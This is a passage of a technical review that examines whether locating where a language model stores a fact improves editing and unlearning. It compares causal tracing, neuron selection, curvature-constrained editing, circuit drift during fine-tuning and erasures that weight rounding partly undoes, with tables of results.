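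BalancedSubnet's small effect on TriviaQA shows that a mask can suppress many memorised passages while leaving most factual recall intact, but not that a mask could remove one fact with as little effect on the rest. A fact about Dublin appears in ordinary sentences, so it probably has more in common with the natural stories than with the random strings. Phone numbers and licence numbers are closer to random strings, so success in erasing them may not extend to facts like the one about Dublin.

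MemSinks would need a different kind of label for facts, since the same fact appears in thousands of texts that share no wording. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling texts by topic or source. A topic label could make it possible to remove what a model learned about Ireland, but not to remove only what it learned about the country's capital.

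## Whether locating weights improves editing and erasure

Correcting or erasing a fact may not require knowing where the model stores it. Most studies that compare changing the located weights with changing other weights find little difference in the answers the model gives immediately afterward. There is some evidence that location matters more when someone later rephrases the question or retrains the model.

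### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that this restores. If noise lowers that probability from 0.92 to 0 and restoring layers 4 to 8 raises it to 0.23, the effect at layer 6 is 0.25.

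They then used ROME to write a false answer into a single layer, repeated this for nine different layers, and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits would score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

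These percentages exaggerate the contrast because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from failures at the last layer.

Hase and colleagues also tried setups that were more likely to show an effect, using MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning and several versions of the editing task. One version erased the right answer and another strengthened it. The version closest to causal tracing trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for scores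 based on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts.

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing depends on finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. The mask that reversed most ROME edits fits this explanation, since it restored old answers that the edits had apparently outweighed. Many papers, including Dai and colleagues' work on knowledge neurons, have supported a claimed location by showing that an intervention there changes the answer, but this is weak evidence if the same intervention works almost anywhere.

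The experiment tested windows of layers, which are far coarser than the weights that an importance score or a mask selects. It also relied on a localisation method that may be inaccurate. A stricter test needs a fact whose location the researchers know.

### Erasing from the right neurons and the wrong ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built such a test for erasure in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set of TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They then picked a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights on the target set, so they knew which weights had changed to store it. Starting from this model each time, they erased the target set in two ways, once by changing only the chosen neurons and once by changing only an equal number of other neurons picked at random.

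Stronger erasure usually does more damage, so comparing two methods at an arbitrary stopping point can favour either one. Lee and colleagues instead blended the models from before and after erasure,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}},$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Their first measure is the area under the curve that plots forgetting against retention, both based on how much of an answer the model can complete word for word. The second is forget quality, TOFU's comparison with a model that never saw the target set, at the point where general utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Higher is better for both, and zero is the best possible forget quality.

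They repeated the comparison with five random seeds and four erasure losses. WGA raises the loss on the target answers, with extra emphasis on words the model is sure of. NPO is one of the losses from WAGLE's tests, DPO adds a reward for the reply "I don't know" to it, and RMU pushes the activations on target text in a fixed random direction. Each cell gives the result for other neurons, then for the true ones:

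| Loss | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo-2-7B | Forget quality, OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 / 0.593 | −10.33 / −10.00 | 0.609 / 0.605 | −13.88 / −13.77 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | −9.45 / −8.56 | 0.638 / 0.639 | −14.19 / −14.33 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | −13.26 / −13.60 | 0.561 / 0.568 | −13.62 / −13.52 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | −13.75 / −13.64 | 0.437 / 0.439 | −12.95 / −13.62 |

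The true neurons did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and no difference was statistically significant. With only five seeds, the test could have missed a small advantage. But the areas never differed by more than 0.007, while results for the same set-up typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between seeds. A test on invented phone numbers and email addresses gave a similar result.

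All of these erasures were poor as measured by forget quality, which started at about −20 and only reached −8.56 for the best erasure in the table. Location could still matter for a method that comes much closer to a model that never saw the data.

Lee and colleagues also tested three existing ways of choosing neurons on models that had learned TOFU with all weights free to change. Using NPO on the top 10% of neurons, they got the following results:

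| Neurons that may change | Area, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Randomly chosen neurons did best on every measure. Because WAGLE normally scores single weights, Lee and colleagues also tested it that way on the Llama model, with 80% of the weights free to change. The areas were nearly equal (0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for a random selection), but forget quality was clearly worse with WAGLE (−13.54 against −11.40). This casts doubt on the gains over random selection in the WAGLE paper's tests, although those used a different model.

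### Cancelling a fact from somewhere else

The structure of a feed-forward layer explains why the wrong neurons can work. Suppose fine-tuning planted a fact by adding $\delta_i$ to the outgoing weights of each neuron $i$ in a set $T$. On input $x$, where neuron $i$ has activation $a_i(x)$, this adds $\sum_{i\in T}a_i(x)\,\delta_i$ to the layer's output. Adding $\epsilon_j$ to the outgoing weights of other neurons $j$, in a set $R$, cancels the planted change whenever

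$$\sum_{j\in R}a_j(x)\,\epsilon_j=-\sum_{i\in T}a_i(x)\,\delta_i.$$

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so a random tenth contains about 1,430. If their activation patterns differ enough from one another, these neurons can cancel the planted change exactly at up to about 1,430 token positions, and approximately at many more. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by training the layers' outputs to match those of the model that never saw the target set. Changing the wrong neurons produced about as close a match as changing the right ones.

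But a weight change that cancels a contribution on some inputs may not cancel it on others. Suppose a planted neuron adds 2 to an email address's logit margin whenever its activation is 1. On the training question, another neuron has an activation of 0.5, so giving it an outgoing weight of −4 brings the total to zero. On a reworded question, the planted neuron's activation might still be 1 while the second neuron's is only 0.1. The second neuron then subtracts only 0.4, leaving 1.6. Resetting the planted neuron's own weight would remove the contribution for any wording.

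This could reconcile Lee and colleagues' results with those on *LACUNA*, where the erasure that changed only the true weights leaked the fewest email addresses after retraining. Before retraining, SimNPO, which ignores location, had almost matched it. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test, so they could have missed such a difference.

The evidence for robustness is still weak, because the two *LACUNA* methods also used different losses and did equally well on phone and licence numbers. In the larger model, both methods leaked largely the same people's email addresses, although these sets were small. The researchers take this to suggest that some profiles are hard to erase by any method. A relearning test on Lee and colleagues' two versions, which differ only in location, would answer the question more directly.

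### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the kind of localisation matters. On their account, some feed-forward layers look up a fact and add it to the vector at the subject's name, and later parts of the model extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to find the extraction parts. Damaging these may block the answer to one form of the question but leave the fact available when the question is asked in other ways.

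They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport 1,567 athletes play and facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset for model editing. For the athletes, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from a layer's activations. They chose the feed-forward parts of the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models. For CounterFact, they first found the components that act directly on the answer's score, then chose the feed-forward layers that most affected the score through those components.

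In each case they fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text. The lookup, output-based and random selections had the same number of weights. One task was to erase the sport of every basketball player. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Parts that may change | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
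|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All parts | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

Changing the parts of the model selected by attribution patching, a fast approximation to causal tracing, erased the facts completely in the original wording, but the model could still recall most of them in multiple choice. Changing the lookup layers worked in both formats, but its advantage over changing the whole model was much smaller than its advantage over attribution patching. In multiple choice, changing the lookup layers and changing the whole model both left accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among the four sports, so the models had at least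 partly learned to avoid the word "basketball".

The random selection is a poor control here because it barely erased anything. Guo and colleagues trained it with the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited it.

Guo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for editing the lookup layers when they edited models to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. In a relearning test, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old answers after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. But an appendix to the paper describes the lookup-layer edits as having competition from edits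 to the whole model, to all feed-forward layers and to random parts. The relearning test is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for finding the lookup layers.

The other tasks are less informative about relearning. When the edit made the model associate every player of one sport with golf, retraining on half of those players restored the correct sport for the rest, regardless of which parts of the model had been edited. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%.

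Probes also recovered the original sport from early layers with near 100% accuracy after output-based edits, and were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers. For the athletes, this check is partly circular because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers.

Guo and colleagues trained L1-penalised masks over single weights, first in the whole model and then only within the parts each localisation method had chosen. In the basketball task, every mask could erase the facts in the original wording, but only the one confined to the lookup layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. For CounterFact, a mask of about six million weights chosen from the whole model removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and only 0.1% of those in the lookup layers. Training a mask on one question format does not favour the source of a fact over the step that turns it into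 an answer, and that step may be easier to break. Limiting the candidate weights, or including several question formats in the target set, should help.

This is consistent with Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, and that a fixed choice among the early to middle layers works better than tracing each fact. Guo and colleagues use the same lookup layers for every athlete, and the feed-forward parts of those layers contain more than a billion weights. Their results are therefore evidence that choosing the right stage of the computation helps, but not that finding the few weights behind one athlete's sport does. Lee and colleagues spread both sets of neurons at random over all layers, so their comparison couldn't detect a benefit from choosing the right layers.

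### Choosing directions to avoid

If a fact can be changed from many places, damage to other knowledge becomes a better basis for choosing among them. *CrispEdit*, from February 2026, uses curvature for this purpose and makes no attempt to find the fact. It minimises the loss on the new answers under the condition

$$(\theta-\theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta-\theta_0)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton curvature on general text. To avoid assuming that training had reached a minimum, the method limits a quantity called a Bregman divergence, which for a language model's loss equals the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions. As in Gong and colleagues' pruning method, this makes curvature the first term that can be nonzero.

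K-FAC makes the calculation affordable. It supplies the two small matrices whose eigenvectors, the columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$, define directions in the weight matrix. At each training step, the method takes the edit's gradient $Q$ and replaces it with

$$Q'=U_{\text{out}}\big((U_{\text{out}}^\top Q\,U_{\text{in}})\odot M\big)U_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

This rewrites the gradient in terms of the directions, sets some of its entries to zero and converts it back. $M$ has a 0 for each high-curvature direction and a 1 for each other direction. In the earlier example with curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1, a 60% threshold would rule out the first direction and let the edit use the other three, which are the ones Merullo and colleagues' edit would delete.

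The researchers made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the outgoing feed-forward weights of five layers. They had the edited model write full answers, because checking only the next word makes many editors look better than they are. These are the results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions:

| Method | New answer, with question-answering instructions | New answer, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K arithmetic | Time |
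|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning one tuned layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 22 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 7 h 19 min |
| *CrispEdit* | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 4 min |

The method made the most successful edits here and left the model's other abilities intact. Its lead was less consistent on the other two sets of facts, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit. When the prompt was the question alone, models edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer more often on both sets (50.5% against 38.4% on CounterFact, and 73.9% against 28.4% on WikiBigEdit), although AlphaEdit again damaged their other abilities.

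Projection using curvature estimated from only 100 text samples also preserved the model's abilities well, while training without projection damaged them seriously. In an image classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian, K-FAC protected old abilities nearly as well as the Hessian did, and a restriction based only on activations did worse.

This is a reason to compute importance scores on the retain set rather than on the fact being edited. Estimating which changes would hurt thousands of ordinary texts is statistically easier than estimating which weights store one fact, and the estimate can be reused for every later edit. But avoiding changes that hurt ordinary texts doesn't remove the old fact. An edit that overrides the fact but leaves it in the weights could score just as well in these tests.

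### Locations that shift during training

A restricted update assumes that the weights a model uses for a task now are also the ones it should change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They looked for circuits, sets of connections between weight matrices, and measured the strength $I(e)$ of a connection $e$ by how much the output changed when they replaced the activation passing through it. The distance between the circuits before and after training is

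$$\sum_e\big|I_{\text{before}}(e)-I_{\text{after}}(e)\big|,$$

scaled to make tasks comparable.

When all weights could change, the circuits changed considerably, even for a task on gendered pronouns that the model could already do. They changed more in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because circuits found on different subsets of the same data also agreed less in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues attribute that disagreement to unfinished learning, but a noisier estimate for attention would produce the same disagreement.

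They then compared three kinds of fine-tuning on arithmetic while trying to preserve performance on general science questions. Changing only the 800 matrices in the original circuit worked better than changing the whole model. Changing 800 random matrices, with the same split between attention and feed-forward parts, worked about as well as changing the circuit, so the benefit seems to have come from freezing most of the model.

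Location helped slightly more with factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues erased either hazardous biological knowledge or the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention:

| Task | Matrices that may change | Target accuracy | Retained accuracy | Movement, attention | Movement, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
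| Biology | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Repeated pattern | All | 12.7% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Repeated pattern | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Repeated pattern | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

For biology, the located matrices beat random ones by 2.0 points on erasure and 1.6 on retained accuracy. For the repeated pattern, both gains were below one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation appears useful in editing and unlearning because factual knowledge is mostly stored in feed-forward layers, which change less. This explanation is plausible, but two tasks with such small differences aren't enough to establish it.

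They also fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, then returned to the original model and trained only the matrices in that later circuit. Arithmetic and retained accuracy were both higher than when they trained the original circuit. This is impractical as a way to save computation, since it starts with the full fine-tuning it is meant to replace, but it shows that the weights a model uses after fine-tuning can be better ones to train than those it uses beforehand.

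Selecting weights by gradient also did markedly better than selecting them by circuit on the measure of movement. The gradient on the new answers identifies the weights that the next update would change most, so a first-order score may be useful for choosing where to write a new fact even if it is poor at finding where the old one is stored.

### Erasures that rounding can undo

Developers often round a model's weights before releasing it, to save memory. A common 4-bit format, NF4, allows each weight only 16 values, scaled to the size of the weights around it. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that rounding can partly undo an erasure. After gradient-based erasure of hazardous biological knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, rounding restored about five percentage points of accuracy. They cite earlier work that reported recovery of up to 83% of the erased knowledge.

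They attribute this to erasure making very small changes to very many weights. In Llama's feed-forward layers, the smallest step between allowed values is about 0.00084, and the average changes made by existing methods were 47 to 828 times smaller. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before the erasure.

That can't be the whole explanation. If a change is 100 times smaller than the rounding step, about one weight in 100 still crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a full step. The average change is therefore about the same as before rounding, and over billions of weights much of its effect should survive. Another possibility is that the erasure relies on contributions closely cancelling each other, and rounding disrupts this by shifting every weight by up to half a step, far more than the erasure did.

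Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, combines localisation with a minimum size for each weight change. It scores connections by their effect on the answer, picks the ten feed-forward layers with the highest totals, and excludes the 1% of their weights with the highest Fisher information on the retain set. After training, it enlarges every change smaller than the rounding step to the size of that step. The method changes about 3.2% of the model's weights. Rounding then lowered accuracy on the target by a further 4.0 points instead of raising it, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

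Enlarging a change does not guarantee that it survives, because NF4's allowed values are unevenly spaced. The minimum change equals the smallest gap between those values, so a weight in a wider gap can still round back to its old value.

Localisation alone was not enough. Restricting gradient-based erasure to three middle layers, which hold 6.6% of the weights, still let 2.7 points of accuracy return. Sadhu and colleagues explain this with a limit on how far each weight can move. If $n$ weights change and their average Fisher information on the retain set is $F$, keeping the rise in retain loss below $\varepsilon$ requires changes no larger than about

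$$\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{nF}}.$$

With $F=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, an erasure could make changes as large as a rounding step only if it changed less than 0.001% of the weights. But by the same formula, MANSU's changes would raise the retain loss by about 90, which would destroy the model. Since the MMLU score barely fell, the true $F$ must be far below 1, and the real limit is much looser than the paper suggests.

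Sadhu and colleagues also compared the located layers with a random selection of the same size, at the same level of forgetting. They recomputed the connection scores after erasure and divided the sum of the changes by the original total. The result was 1.14 for the located layers and 0.74 for the random ones. They interpret the higher figure as evidence that the erasure dismantled the stored knowledge, but changing the layers with the highest scores is likely to alter those scores most. The comparison also shows that changing random layers could produce the same amount of forgetting.

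MANSU makes its selection based on effects on the output, and the selection includes the last three of Llama's 32 layers. Guo and colleagues' account implies that such a method is likely to find the parts that read a fact out and leave the fact itself in earlier layers. MANSU's erasure survives rounding, but that doesn't rule this out, because the rounding test involves no new training and no new kinds of question.
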